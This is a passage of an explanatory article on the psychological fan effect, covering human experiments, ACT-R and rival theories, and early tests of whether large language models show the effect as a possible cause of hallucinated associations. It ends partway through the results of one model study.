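# The Fan Effect in Large Language Models and Its Possible Link to Hallucinated Associations

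## What the fan effect is and how a language model could show it

The fan effect is a pattern in human memory: the more facts a person has learned about something, the slower and less accurate they are at verifying any one of them. Suppose someone memorises four facts: the doctor is in the park, the doctor is in the bank, the doctor is in the school, and the pilot is in the museum. On average, they will take longer to answer whether the doctor is in the bank than whether the pilot is in the museum, and they will be wrong slightly more often. This happens even though the list states each fact only once, because the doctor is linked to more places than the pilot.

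Psychologists have studied the effect since John R. Anderson's experiments of 1974. Large language models also answer questions about named people and places, and they sometimes assert links that do not exist. A fan effect might help explain these errors, and a few researchers have looked for one in the models since 2024. Direct tests are still rare, and much of the evidence concerns related kinds of interference.

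### The list and the test

A cue is a word or name used to look up a memory. "Doctor" and "pilot" are cues, and so are the places, since we can also ask who is in the park. The fan of a cue is the number of different facts linked to it, so the doctor has a fan of three, and the pilot and each of the places have a fan of one. Adding "the pilot is in the park" to the list would raise the fan of both the pilot and the park to two.

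After the study phase, participants take a yes/no test. A target is a test item that was in the studied list, such as "the doctor is in the school". A foil is a false item. Experimenters usually build foils the way Anderson (1983) describes in *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory*, by pairing studied people with studied places in new combinations. To reject a recombined foil such as "the pilot is in the park", a participant has to know which person was paired with which place. "The pilot is in the airport" would be much easier to reject, because "airport" was not in the list and a participant could answer from that word alone.

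The hit rate is the share of targets that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of foils that get one. Neither means much alone, since someone who says yes to everything has a perfect hit rate. Researchers therefore combine them in a measure called d-prime:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, works through a test with 25 old and 25 new faces. A participant who says yes to 21 old faces and 4 new ones has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16. The z values are about 0.99 and −0.99, so d-prime is about 2.0. A second participant, with rates of 0.98 and 0.50, also has a d-prime of about 2.0 but gets only 74% of the answers right, compared with 84% for the first. The two tell old faces from new equally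 well, but the second scores lower because they are more inclined to say yes.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that d-prime is unaffected by response bias only if the evidence for old and for new items is normally distributed with equal spread. D-prime also has no finite value when the hit or false-alarm rate is exactly 0 or 1, which easily happens when a capable model is tested on a short list. Wixted corrects for this by counting half an error, so 25 hits out of 25 become 24.5 out of 25, or 0.98.

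### Probabilities in place of reaction times

In people, the fan effect appears mainly as a delay in responding. A language model requires a different measure because of how it produces an answer.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a stack of layers revises that representation one layer at a time. The model then converts the final representation into a score for every token in its vocabulary (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025, *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The model outputs one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

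A model uses the same number of layers for easy and hard questions, so its response time would mostly reflect the hardware and the length of the prompt. The probabilities it gives to possible answers do vary, however. Suppose a model has read the list and gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and "no" 0.05 for the pilot in the museum, but 0.70 and 0.30 for the doctor in the bank. "Yes" is correct both times, but the second answer rests on weaker evidence. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, express this as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "old" divided by the probability of "new". With "yes" as "old" and "no" as "new", the invented numbers above give ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 for the pilot and ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.8 for the doctor. A value of zero means the two responses are equally likely.

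In *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) use the probabilities of the words "present" and "absent" as a stand-in for response times. They warn that the two are not necessarily analogous, but defend the method indirectly. People are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is, and earlier work found that model probabilities track this kind of difference. A model can therefore show the fan effect on accuracy directly, but researchers have only a stand-in for its effect on response time.

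Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the number of tokens they use may be a counterpart to human reaction time. The three studies below compared the two without varying fan. Andrea de Varda and colleagues found in 2025, according to MIT News, that the problems that take people longest also require the most processing from the models. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, had 120 people and seven reasoning models choose the better of two explanations for 160 short stories. With prompt length held constant, the correlations between token counts and human reaction times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. An eighth model without reasoning training reached 0.20, so the link may depend little on that training. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) made the comparison with invented words and found no general correspondence.

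### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

A model can get a fact from its prompt or from its training. An in-context fact appears in the prompt, like the doctor's location in the list above. An in-weights fact is learned in training and stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Reading a prompt does not change those parameters, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so an in-context fact is available only while it is in the prompt.

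The model also retrieves in-context and in-weights facts differently. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), it retrieves in-context facts by going through the whole prompt again at every query, using attention, the operation that lets each position in a text draw on earlier positions. An experiment in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) shows this for a single fact. The prompt stated that the user's dog was called Pepper and then asked for the dog's name. When the researchers stopped a small model's answer from attending to "Pepper", the model lost about 59% of the benefit of having the fact in its prompt. Blocking attention to the word "dog" in the question caused no loss, so the model was largely copying the name from the prompt. An in-weights fact is not in the prompt, so the model has to produce the answer from the cue and its parameters. *How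 do language models learn facts?* (2025) likewise separates research on memories in the weights from research on recall from context.

Researchers can control the fan exactly when they list the facts in the prompt, and Cao and colleagues use facts that exist nowhere else. But when a model makes a false claim about a celebrity without a document in the prompt, the claim comes from its weights, where competing facts are hard to count exactly. Roberts and colleagues studied both sources. For the weights, they used typicality, or how good an example of its category an item is, which is a looser measure than the number of facts. A fan effect for facts in the prompt makes one for facts in the weights more plausible, but the two need separate evidence.

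### How often is not how many

Fan is the number of different facts linked to a person, place or work. Fact frequency is how often one particular fact appears in a text or training corpus, and entity frequency is the total number of times the person, place or work is mentioned. A corpus that mentions someone 1,000 times may repeat one fact 1,000 times or include 100 facts 10 times each. The table adds two more cases.

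| Person | Entity frequency | Fan | Frequency of the tested fact | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 100% |
| B | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1% |
| C | 1,000 | 100 | 901 | 90.1% |
| D | 10 | 1 | 10 | 100% |

A person who is mentioned frequently therefore does not necessarily have a high fan. Someone famous for a single event can resemble person A, while a minor official whose one web page lists forty positions has a fan of forty and hardly any mentions.

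The table also shows why fan is hard to test in isolation. If a model does worse on B than on A, the cause may be the higher fan or the fact appearing a hundred times less often in the corpus. Comparing B with D removes that problem, since both tested facts occur ten times, but B has a hundred times as many mentions overall. Entity frequency equals fan multiplied by average fact frequency, so changing fan always changes at least one of the other two. Researchers usually hold fact frequency fixed and let entity frequency grow with fan.

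Anderson compared a cue that had two facts with a cue that had four, and made the tested fact three of the six repetitions for each cue. Fan then had little or no effect on speed. When fan was equal and frequency differed, frequency had a large effect. In further work from his laboratory, people responded more slowly to a fact they had studied four times if its one competitor had appeared eight times rather than twice. Anderson concluded that speed depends on a fact's share of the repetitions. In an ordinary fan experiment, each of N facts has a share of 1/N, so the share falls whenever the fan rises and the two effects can't be separated. If the same held for models, the dominant fact about person C would be nearly as safe from interference as the only fact about person A, even though person C has a fan of 100.

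Familiarity with a person can even reverse the expected pattern. Anderson's subjects took 2.16 seconds to confirm that Ted Kennedy was a senator and 2.50 seconds for the less famous Birch Bayh, although they presumably knew far more about Kennedy. Those materials lacked controls, but Anderson reports that later studies with better-controlled materials gave the same result. A study that sorts people by how often a corpus names them measures entity frequency, and readers can learn little about fan from it unless someone also counts the facts about each person.

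### Three causes of a wrong answer

A hallucinated association is a claim in a model's output that links two real things without support from the model's training data or prompt, such as crediting a real novelist with a real novel that someone else wrote. Crediting her with a novel that does not exist is also a hallucination, in the wider sense of an unsupported or fabricated answer, but it does not link two real things. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses the nearest published term, "associated hallucination", for false answers that draw on what the model has learned to associate with the subject of the question. Unlike a hallucinated association, an associated hallucination is defined by how the model produces the answer rather than by the answer's content.

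Models sometimes answer questions about facts they never learned. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports results on questions about invented subjects, for which the only correct response is to decline. The models often gave an answer anyway, and how often they did so depended strongly on the type of relation in the question, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84 across four models. These errors are not evidence of a fan effect, because the models had no stored facts about the subjects that could interfere.

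In other cases the model has learned the fact but gives a competing answer instead. For example, Chicago is a strong competitor when the question is about the capital of Illinois, which is Springfield. Hu and colleagues found that on questions like this, a mid-sized model can favour the wrong city in its middle layers and the right one later, while a small model may favour the wrong city throughout. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives a similar account, in which one part of the input is so strongly associated with a wrong answer that it outweighs the rest.

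Distinguishing this kind of failure from missing knowledge requires a second question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the term "semantic illusion" for cases where a model gets a fact wrong but answers an equivalent question correctly. Such failures appear to be common. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the tested facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason first. These results do not show whether a competing association caused each failure.

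A model may also accept a false pairing because its parts are familiar. Familiarity here means evidence that the model has met the parts of a statement before, whether or not it met them together. If the pilot and the park are both familiar, a model that relies on familiarity will tend to accept "The pilot is in the park", even if no correct fact competes with it. Outside the laboratory, a user may supply the false pair by asking why a novelist wrote a book that someone else wrote.

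A list test can separate the last two causes to some extent. If rival associations keep the model from recognizing the studied facts, the hit rate should fall as fan rises. If familiarity is the cause, the false-alarm rate on recombined foils should rise with fan, while the hit rate may not change. This is closer to what Cao and colleagues saw in GPT-4.1, which made most of its errors on foils. Errors about real people are harder to attribute to one cause. A famous name has more potential rivals and is more familiar, but the model is also more likely to have learned the fact in question. Error rates could therefore fall with fame even if a fan effect tended to raise them.

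## Experiments on people and the theories built on them

In Anderson's 1974 experiment, people memorised 26 sentences that each put a person in a place, such as "A lawyer is in the park". Each person appeared in one, two or three of the sentences, and so did each place. They then answered questions like "Where are the lawyers?" and "Who is in the park?" until they could list every answer without a mistake. They took the yes/no test, with recombined foils, only after that, so failure to learn the sentences could not explain slow answers.

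The table gives average times from this experiment, as Anderson reported them in 1983. Each figure averages over people with one, two and three facts.

| Facts about the place | Time to accept a target | Time to reject a recombined foil |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 s | 1.23 s |
| 2 | 1.20 s | 1.30 s |
| 3 | 1.25 s | 1.40 s |

Two extra facts about the place added 0.08 seconds to a correct "yes" and 0.17 seconds to a correct "no". When the person and the place each had three facts, participants took 1.36 seconds to respond to targets and 1.47 seconds to respond to foils. They made few errors and usually corrected themselves immediately after pressing the wrong key, so Anderson attributed the errors to time pressure rather than failures of memory.

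Pictures produce the effect too. In 1978 Anderson and Paulson assembled faces from interchangeable hair, eyes, mouths and chins, and taught people each face's profession. People took longer to judge a face when its critical features had appeared in three studied faces instead of one.

### Slower, or also less accurate

Anderson's participants knew the list perfectly, so his experiment is a poor test of whether fan also lowers accuracy. Schneider and Anderson (2012) used a method that separates speed from accuracy. People must answer as soon as they get a signal, which comes at a varying delay after the test item. Accuracy is near chance after a very short delay, rises as the delay grows, and then levels off. According to Cao and colleagues, a higher fan made accuracy rise more slowly but did not change its final level. In Wickelgren and Corbett's data from 1977, accuracy for high-fan pairs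 also levelled off at a lower point. Their participants had studied the material only briefly, which may explain the difference. On that reading, a higher fan lowers people's final accuracy only when they don't know the facts well; otherwise it just slows them down.

Link, Frassinelli and colleagues (2026) replicated the fan effect in *The Connection Between Associative Memory and Semantic Similarity*. They taught 24 Dutch person-place sentences to people in a laboratory and online, and analysed the answers of 134 of them. Participants practised for two rounds by picking the right person or place from four options. They answered 83% of test items correctly when the person and the place each had two facts, 79% when the person had four, and 78% when the place had four. Average response times rose from 1.82 to 1.88 seconds. Anderson's participants had to list all the facts about each cue, which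 could have made them aware of its fan. Link and colleagues found the effect without asking for such a list.

### Famous people and similar words

Invented facts can also interfere with things people already know. In 1976 Lewis and Anderson had people learn false statements about famous figures, such as "George Washington wrote Tom Sawyer" and "Napoleon Bonaparte was a singer", and treat them as true in a fantasy world. On the test, participants had to say yes to anything that was true in either the real world or the fantasy world, and no to everything else.

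People took longer to recognise an invented fact when they had learned more invented facts about the same person. They also took longer to confirm real facts about that person and to reject false ones. For example, someone who had learned several invented facts about Washington was slower to confirm that he crossed the Delaware. People still responded much faster to real facts than to invented ones, presumably because they had seen the real ones so often before.

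The sentence about Washington and Tom Sawyer looks like a hallucinated association, but the participants had studied that link, so they were right to accept it. The experiment shows that new associations slow access to old facts, but it does not establish whether they lead people to assert links they never learned.

In their second experiment, Link and colleagues removed the repetition, so every person and every place appeared in only one sentence, but some of the words were close in meaning. For example, a participant might learn that the admiral is in the abyss and the colonel is in the factory. The similar words came in groups of two or four. The researchers chose them with the help of word-vector models, programs that learn how similar words are from the contexts in which they appear.

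Among the 97 participants in the analysis, accuracy fell only from 93% to 92% as the groups grew from two words to four. Average response times rose from 1.85 seconds to 1.92 when the people were similar and to 1.90 when the places were similar. There was moderate evidence that people recognized targets more slowly with the larger groups. The data were about four times as likely under a statistical model with this effect as under one without it, compared with 35 times in the experiment with repeated words. The larger groups did not make people noticeably less accurate on foils.

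Each word in this experiment belonged to a single fact, so it had a fan of one. The result therefore concerns interference between similar cues, which is related to the fan effect but broader. If it holds up, facts about similar people may interfere with recalling facts from a person's name, even when little is known about that person.

### When extra facts do no harm

If every new fact slowed recall of all the others, experts would be the slowest to answer questions about their own subject. Anderson called this a paradox, and the quick answers people gave about Ted Kennedy are one example.

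Practice resolves part of the paradox. In one of Anderson's experiments, people judged each sentence 24 times a day, five days a week, for five weeks, or 600 times in all. At first, they were clearly slower on sentences whose words also appeared elsewhere in the list than on sentences whose words did not. Judgment times for both kinds fell at the same proportional rate toward the same limit of 0.36 seconds, at which the fan effect would vanish. Hayes-Roth had reached a similar conclusion in 1977.

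Learning another fact about a person may not slow recognition if it connects the facts already learned. Smith, Adams and Schorr (1978) had people learn that Marty produced a sour note and that he realised his seam was split. Adding an unrelated third fact, that he painted an old barn, slowed recognition as usual. When the third fact was that he played damaged bagpipes, it connected the first two and did not slow recognition.

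Reder and Anderson suspected that people took a shortcut. Someone who knows that Marty's facts all concern bagpipes can say yes to any sentence about bagpipes without recalling the one they studied. In 1980, they tested this by teaching people facts about a doctor's train journey and varying the foils. When the foils were about something else, such as the doctor putting soap in a washer, extra facts about the journey did not slow people down. Other foils also described train travel, but the list had linked them to a different person. With these foils the shortcut no longer worked, people took much longer, and a large fan effect returned.

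Some participants also learned a second set of facts about the doctor, for instance about running. This second theme slowed them down, but the number of facts in it made no difference when the question was about the train journey. Anderson explained this by adding a level to the network. "Doctor" links to a node for each theme, and each node links to the facts within that theme, so a person can skip everything under the wrong node. Reder and Ross also concluded from the earlier studies that people do not search through all the facts they know about someone.

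In experiments presented in 1981, Reder and Ross told participants to accept any statement that fitted what they had learned, whether or not they had studied that exact sentence. Participants answered faster when they knew more facts about a statement's theme, the reverse of the usual fan effect. Anderson's computer simulation reproduced the reversal because each additional fact gave activation another path to the theme.

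Outside that experiment, anyone who uses this strategy of accepting statements because they fit the theme will also accept plausible statements that are false. Knowing more about the theme makes them accept these statements faster.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the shortcut explains everything. *Memory search without interference* (Myers, O'Brien and colleagues, 1984) examined Reder and Anderson's claim that facts on one theme still interfere whenever people have to search memory for the exact fact. In that study and several others, integrating the facts could eliminate the fan effect. Interference therefore depends on how closely the facts belong together as well as how many there are, so a count of facts about a real person can exaggerate the expected interference.

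### Activation and ACT-R

Anderson explained the delays with spreading activation. In this theory, memory is a network in which concepts such as "lawyer" and "park" are linked to the facts that contain them. Reading a test sentence activates its concepts, and activation spreads along their links. A person recognises a fact when enough combined activation from its concepts reaches it. Each concept can send out only a limited amount of activation, so an additional link leaves less for the others.

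ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking that Anderson and his colleagues developed, puts this into an equation. The activation of fact *i* is:

Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ Wⱼ Sⱼᵢ, with Sⱼᵢ = S − ln(fanⱼ)

B is the fact's base-level activation, which reflects its past use. The sum runs over the cues in the test sentence. W is the share of attention a cue receives, and Sⱼᵢ is the strength of its link to the fact. Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, a cue linked to only one fact has the maximum link strength, S. The strength falls by 0.69 when the fan rises from one to two, and by another 0.69 when it rises from two to four.

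Link and colleagues give the usual formula for turning activation (A) into retrieval time (T), T = F × e⁻ᴬ, where F is a scaling constant. In an example with invented values, B is 0, S is 2, F is one second, and the person and the place each receive half of the attention.

| Person fan | Place fan | Activation | Retrieval time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 2.00 + 0.5 × 2.00 = 2.00 | 0.14 s |
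| 2 | 1 | 0.5 × 1.31 + 0.5 × 2.00 = 1.65 | 0.19 s |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 × 1.31 + 0.5 × 1.31 = 1.31 | 0.27 s |

Doubling both fans doubles the retrieval time, but if reading the sentence and pressing the key take another second, the total rises only from 1.14 to 1.27 seconds. A large change in retrieval time can therefore look small in the total response time, as it does in Anderson's data.

The same activation also determines accuracy. The probability of retrieving the fact is:

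P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))

Here τ is the level of activation that retrieval requires and s is the amount of noise. With τ at 0 and s at 0.5, the probability of retrieval falls from 98% when both fans are one to 93% when both are two. Raising B from 0 to 2 puts both probabilities above 99% and shrinks the difference in retrieval time from about 0.14 seconds to 0.02. This agrees with the results on practice, although in 1983 Anderson had explained them differently, by supposing that practised concepts can send out more activation.

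The equation gives the activation of stored facts only, so ACT-R needs an additional assumption to explain how people reject recombined foils, which were never stored. Anderson first proposed that people wait a certain time for activation from the person and the place to meet, and if it doesn't, they conclude that they never studied the pair. They have to wait longer when the cues have a high fan, because otherwise they would reject studied facts that are slow to retrieve. This explains why fan also slows the rejection of foils.

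King and Anderson found support for this in 1976. Their participants learned pairs of sentences such as "The doctor touched the debutante" and "The doctor amused the lawyer", and then judged whether a verb and a noun came from the same sentence. "Touched lawyer" is a foil because its words come from different sentences, but both sentences are about the doctor. People rejected such foils more slowly, and accepted more of them by mistake, than foils from two sentences with different subjects. A shared subject made no difference for targets, whose words did come from the same sentence. Activation from the verb and the noun had apparently met through the doctor, and participants either mistook this for a memory of the pair or needed time to rule it out.

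An experiment by Glucksberg and McCloskey (1981) supports the same conclusion. People who had learned nothing about whether John has a rifle quickly said that they did not know. Those who had memorised the sentence "It is not known whether John has the rifle" took longer to give the same answer, since they had to retrieve and evaluate what they had memorised.

Many later theories replace waiting with a comparison. *A whole-task brain model of associative recognition* (Borst, Aubin and Stewart, 2023) describes a model that first uses a quick familiarity check to reject pairs of completely new words. If the words are familiar, the model retrieves the most similar studied pair, compares it with the pair on the screen, and answers "no" if they don't match. The model has 810,000 simulated neurons and matched the response times of people who had learned 32 word pairs. Retrieval took longer for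 words that belonged to two pairs, because the stored pairs were harder to tell apart.

This way of rejecting foils has a logical weakness at higher fans. If each person is in only one place, remembering that the lawyer is in the church proves that "The lawyer is in the bank" is false. But if the lawyer may be in several places, that memory doesn't rule out the bank. A participant would have to recall all of the lawyer's locations to reject the sentence, and one who stops too early has to guess.

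ACT-R's formula also takes the strength of the links as given. In *An Account of Interference in Associative Memory*, Thomson, Harrison and colleagues let the links develop with experience and predicted response times and error rates for both targets and foils. So activation theories can explain false alarms, but only with assumptions beyond the division of activation among facts.

### One scene or several

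In its simplest form, ACT-R treats the person and place cues alike, so it should make no difference whether one lawyer is in three places or one place contains three people. Anderson's original response times roughly agreed with this, but Radvansky and Zacks got a different result in 1991 with objects in places. Their fan effect was smaller when a place had several objects than when an object had several places, according to *Differential fan effect and attentional focus* (Sohn, Anderson and colleagues, 2004).

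Radvansky and Zacks had predicted this from the theory of mental models, which represent situations rather than separate sentences. A park containing a lawyer, a doctor and a pilot is a single scene, so there is only one model to search, whatever the fan of "park". A lawyer who is in the park, the church and the bank requires three scenes, because nobody can be in three places at once. On this account, the slowdown depends on how many scenes contain the cue, and the ordinary fan effect appears only when each fact needs its own scene. The same reasoning applies to Marty and his bagpipes, since the note, the seam and the instrument can all belong to one episode.

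Radvansky, Spieler and Zacks (1993) had again found more interference under some conditions than others, and in 1999 the two camps debated the explanation in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*. Anderson and Reder argued that ACT-R could explain the pattern without mental models if people pay more attention to one cue than to the other. Radvansky (1999) replied in *The Fan Effect*, defending the mental-model account.

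Unequal attention can produce the pattern. If the person receives 0.7 of the attention and the place 0.3, doubling the person's fan lowers the fact's activation by 0.7 × ln 2 ≈ 0.49, while doubling the place's fan lowers it by only 0.21. But reversing the weights would produce the opposite pattern, so the explanation is convincing only if researchers have independent reason to think that people attended more to the person. Researchers can use mental models to make a prediction in advance, but only if it is clear which facts would fit into one scene. This is much easier to judge for people in a park than for the facts in a biography.

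The Dutch replication gives little support to either theory. In the laboratory, going from two facts to four added 10 milliseconds when the extra facts were about the person and 57 when they were about the place, contrary to what mental models would suggest. Online, it added 141 milliseconds for the person and 3 for the place. Link and colleagues varied the person's fan for half of the participants and the place's fan for the other half, so differences between the groups may explain some of these results.

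### A cue that predicts less

The equations so far describe how activation divides but do not explain why memory should work this way. Anderson later offered an explanation in the rational analysis of memory, which assumes that memory is adapted to its environment. A useful memory makes it easiest to retrieve the facts a person is most likely to need. If "pilot" has only ever led to one fact, hearing the word is a good sign that this fact is needed. If "doctor" has led to three facts equally often, each has only a one in three chance of being the right one.

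Link and colleagues show how ACT-R's formula follows from this. The strength of the link between cue *j* and fact *i* is the logarithm of how much the cue raises the probability that the fact is needed:

Sⱼᵢ = log [P(i | j) / P(i)]

Suppose that memory contains m facts and that each is equally likely to be needed, so P(i) is 1/m. Once cue j is known, only the facts linked to it remain candidates, so P(i | j) is 1/fan. Dividing P(i | j) by P(i) gives m/fan, so Sⱼᵢ = log m − log(fan). The maximum strength S in ACT-R is therefore the logarithm of the number of facts in memory. For a list of 26 facts, Sⱼᵢ is 3.26 for a cue linked to one fact and 2.56 for a cue linked to two.

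The version with probabilities is more general than the one with fan because it does not require the facts to be equally likely. Person C in the earlier table had 100 facts, one of which accounted for 90.1% of the mentions. The formula with fan subtracts ln(100) = 4.6 from the strength of each fact. The formula with probabilities subtracts only −ln(0.901) = 0.10 from the strength of the dominant fact. This agrees with Anderson's results on relative frequency.

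The quantity in the formula, called pointwise mutual information, is also common in language technology. Skip-gram is an early neural network that represents words as lists of numbers and learns to predict which words occur near each other. Under certain assumptions, multiplying two words' lists number by number and adding the results gives approximately the pointwise mutual information of the two words, apart from a constant.

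Link and colleagues trained a skip-gram model on the sentences from their first experiment. The measured association was 1.73 for words with two facts and 1.22 for words with four. The difference was 0.51, compared with 0.69 from ACT-R's formula. For the similar words in their second experiment, the two values were nearly equal before training on the sentences, and 2.96 and 2.79 afterwards. A network can therefore develop a fan-like difference just by learning to predict words. Large language models also learn by predicting words, so they might develop a similar difference, but skip-gram, unlike them, has no attention and cannot read a list of facts in a prompt.

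Another proposal, which came from work on the COBWEB model, is that the fan effect is a case of typicality. COBWEB, a computer model of category learning that Douglas Fisher published in 1987, sorts items into categories and records how often each feature occurs in them. A feature is most useful if most members of a category have it and few other things do. Each studied fact can be treated as a very small category, with its person and place as features. Those words identify the fact perfectly if they occur in no other fact, as feathers identify a bird, but less well if other facts share them. A fact with shared words therefore resembles an atypical member of its category.

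This would link experiments on short lists to what people know about ordinary categories, and Roberts and colleagues drew on the idea when they tested language models. However, something can be typical of its category even when people know many facts about it. A robin is a typical bird because it has the features that most birds have, not because people know few facts about robins. Someone who knows a great deal about robins and almost nothing about shoebills might still be quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird. A typicality effect is therefore evidence for a fan effect only to the extent that one accepts the theory connecting them.

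### Adding up all the matches

According to global-matching theories, people judge a test item by comparing it with everything in memory at once and adding up the similarities, rather than by retrieving a particular fact. The total is a sense of familiarity, and they say yes if it exceeds a criterion.

The following example uses made-up numbers to show what this means for fan. In it, every person and every place has the same fan. A studied sentence that matches the test item completely counts as 1, and one that shares only the person or only the place counts as 0.125, which is one half cubed. Cubing the similarity keeps a few half matches from outweighing a full one.

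A target matches itself, which gives 1. Its person appears in fan − 1 other sentences, and so does its place, so there are 2 × (fan − 1) half matches. The total is:

1 + 0.125 × 2 × (fan − 1) = 0.75 + 0.25 × fan

A recombined foil matches no sentence in full. Its person and its place each appear in a number of sentences equal to the fan, so its total is 0.125 × 2 × fan = 0.25 × fan. The target's total is always 0.75 higher, but both totals rise with fan.

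In this example, the criterion stays at 0.625, halfway between the totals for the target and the foil at a fan of one. The totals vary from item to item, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25.

| Fan | Target total | Foil total | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 93% | 7% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 99% | 31% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.75 | over 99.9% | 69% |
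| 4 | 1.75 | 1.00 | over 99.9% | 93% |

D-prime is 0.75/0.25 = 3 in every row, so targets and foils remain equally easy to tell apart. Yet with equal numbers of targets and foils, the share of correct answers falls from 93% to 53%, because almost every item comes to look familiar enough for a "yes". Someone could avoid this drop by raising the criterion by 0.25 for each additional fact, but they would have to notice the fan of each test item.

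The assumption of constant noise is also doubtful. If every half match adds random variation, the totals become more variable as fan rises, and d-prime falls even though the average difference between targets and foils stays at 0.75. A fall in d-prime is therefore compatible with global matching, and only a fall in the hit rate would clearly count against the simple version.

Dual-process theories combine this kind of familiarity with recollection, the retrieval of a specific fact. More associations make a target harder to recollect but also more familiar, so its hit rate can rise or fall. For a recombined foil, the added familiarity only makes a "yes" more likely. Experiments on people are consistent with this. Overlap between studied pairs usually raises the false-alarm rate, while the hit rate falls in some experiments and rises in others.

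### Predictions for targets and foils

The theories differ most in the errors they predict. In ACT-R with the waiting rule, weak activation causes a "no", which is wrong for a target and right for a foil. Dividing activation among more facts should therefore reduce hits before it produces false alarms. False alarms require something else, such as an indirect connection. In King and Anderson's experiment, a shared doctor connected two words that did not belong together. Higher fan creates more of these connections. For example, if the doctor and the lawyer are both in the park and the lawyer is also in the church, the doctor is connected to the church through the park and the lawyer.

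| Theory | Targets as fan rises | Recombined foils as fan rises |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | Slower answers, and fewer hits if the facts are poorly learned | Slower rejection, and more false alarms where other facts connect the two parts |
| Mental models | Slower answers only if the facts need separate scenes | Slower rejection if there are more scenes to check |
| Rational analysis | Harder retrieval as each fact's share of the cue's uses falls | No prediction without a further rule for saying no |
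| Typicality | Weaker recognition as other facts share the same person or place | No separate prediction |
| Global matching | A stable or rising hit rate | A rising false-alarm rate if the criterion stays fixed |
| Recollection plus familiarity | A hit rate that can fall or rise | A rising false-alarm rate unless people recollect the true pairs |

Hit rates alone may be too coarse to distinguish these predictions. When a participant or model already recognises 99% of the targets, the hit rate has almost no room to rise, and a modest loss of activation may not cause any misses. Log-odds can keep changing even after the answers have become uniformly correct. If they track the underlying evidence, the log-odds for targets should fall with fan under ACT-R and rise with fan under simple global matching, even where both theories are compatible with a hit rate close to 100%.

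## The first tests on language models, with lists in the prompt

In November 2024, Roberts and colleagues published the first study that looked for a fan effect in large language models. They put lists in the prompt and measured how confidently the model judged whether an item was on the list. One of their two experiments repeats Anderson's design with people in places, so it tests the fan effect directly. The other uses lists of everyday things, such as birds and tools, and concerns interference between similar items. The six models they tested (RoBERTa, GPT-2, Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and SOLAR) came out between 2019 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones.

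### Typical and unusual birds

The experiment with everyday things uses ratings that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published in 1975. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) reports that 209 native English speakers rated how good an example of its category each item was. The ten categories were furniture, tools, toys, weapons, sports, vegetables, clothing, birds, fruit and vehicles, with 50 to 60 items in each.

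Roberts and colleagues listed a random half of a category's items in the prompt, once each. They instructed the model to answer "present" or "absent" and gave an example of each answer. In their printed example, the list has 27 birds and the prompt ends with "According to the list, robin is". Robin is not on the list, so the next word should be "absent". The researchers recorded the probabilities of both words for every item in the category, and repeated this with ten different lists.

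They expected the model to be less confident about typical items. A robin resembles many other birds, so it should be easier to confuse with something on the list than an ostrich. This is the reverse of the ordinary typicality effect, in which people confirm that a robin is a bird more quickly than they confirm that an ostrich is.

Each listed bird appears only once, so its fan in the prompt is one, and nobody counted the facts about robins in the training data. The experiment is therefore closer to Link and colleagues' test with similar words than to a fan experiment. Roberts and colleagues still conclude that the fan effect is a special case of typicality, as the work on COBWEB had proposed. But in COBWEB, a fact with a high fan resembles an *atypical* member of a category, whereas Roberts and colleagues expected the typical items to suffer the interference. Even a clear result would therefore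 be weak support for their conclusion.

### Fifty copies of each model

A single model might show a pattern by chance, so the researchers made 50 slightly altered copies of each model and took the median of their answers. The method comes from Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*. Each copy has randomly chosen units of the network switched off, and the same units stay off for every question. The 2023 paper recommends switching off about a tenth of the units, because higher rates brought no benefit and the correlations disappeared when more than half were off. The researchers chose 50 copies as a compromise between statistical reliability and the amount of computing required.

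The precaution seems worthwhile, because when the same group tested for typicality effects in 2023, the original models showed stronger effects overall than their copies did. But all 50 copies share the same training, so they are much less independent than 50 human participants. Copies of Mistral, for instance, can show that a result survives small changes to that model, but not that other models would produce it. The 2023 paper does not claim that the copies resemble a group of people.

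### Results for the category lists

Anderson's effect concerned correct answers, so Roberts and colleagues tried to analyse only the items a model had judged correctly. In plots of the probabilities, they saw a distinct upper group, and they discarded everything below a cut-off they called the noise floor. Mistral's cut-off was 0.35 for absent items and 0.5 for present ones, and SOLAR's was 0.2 for both.

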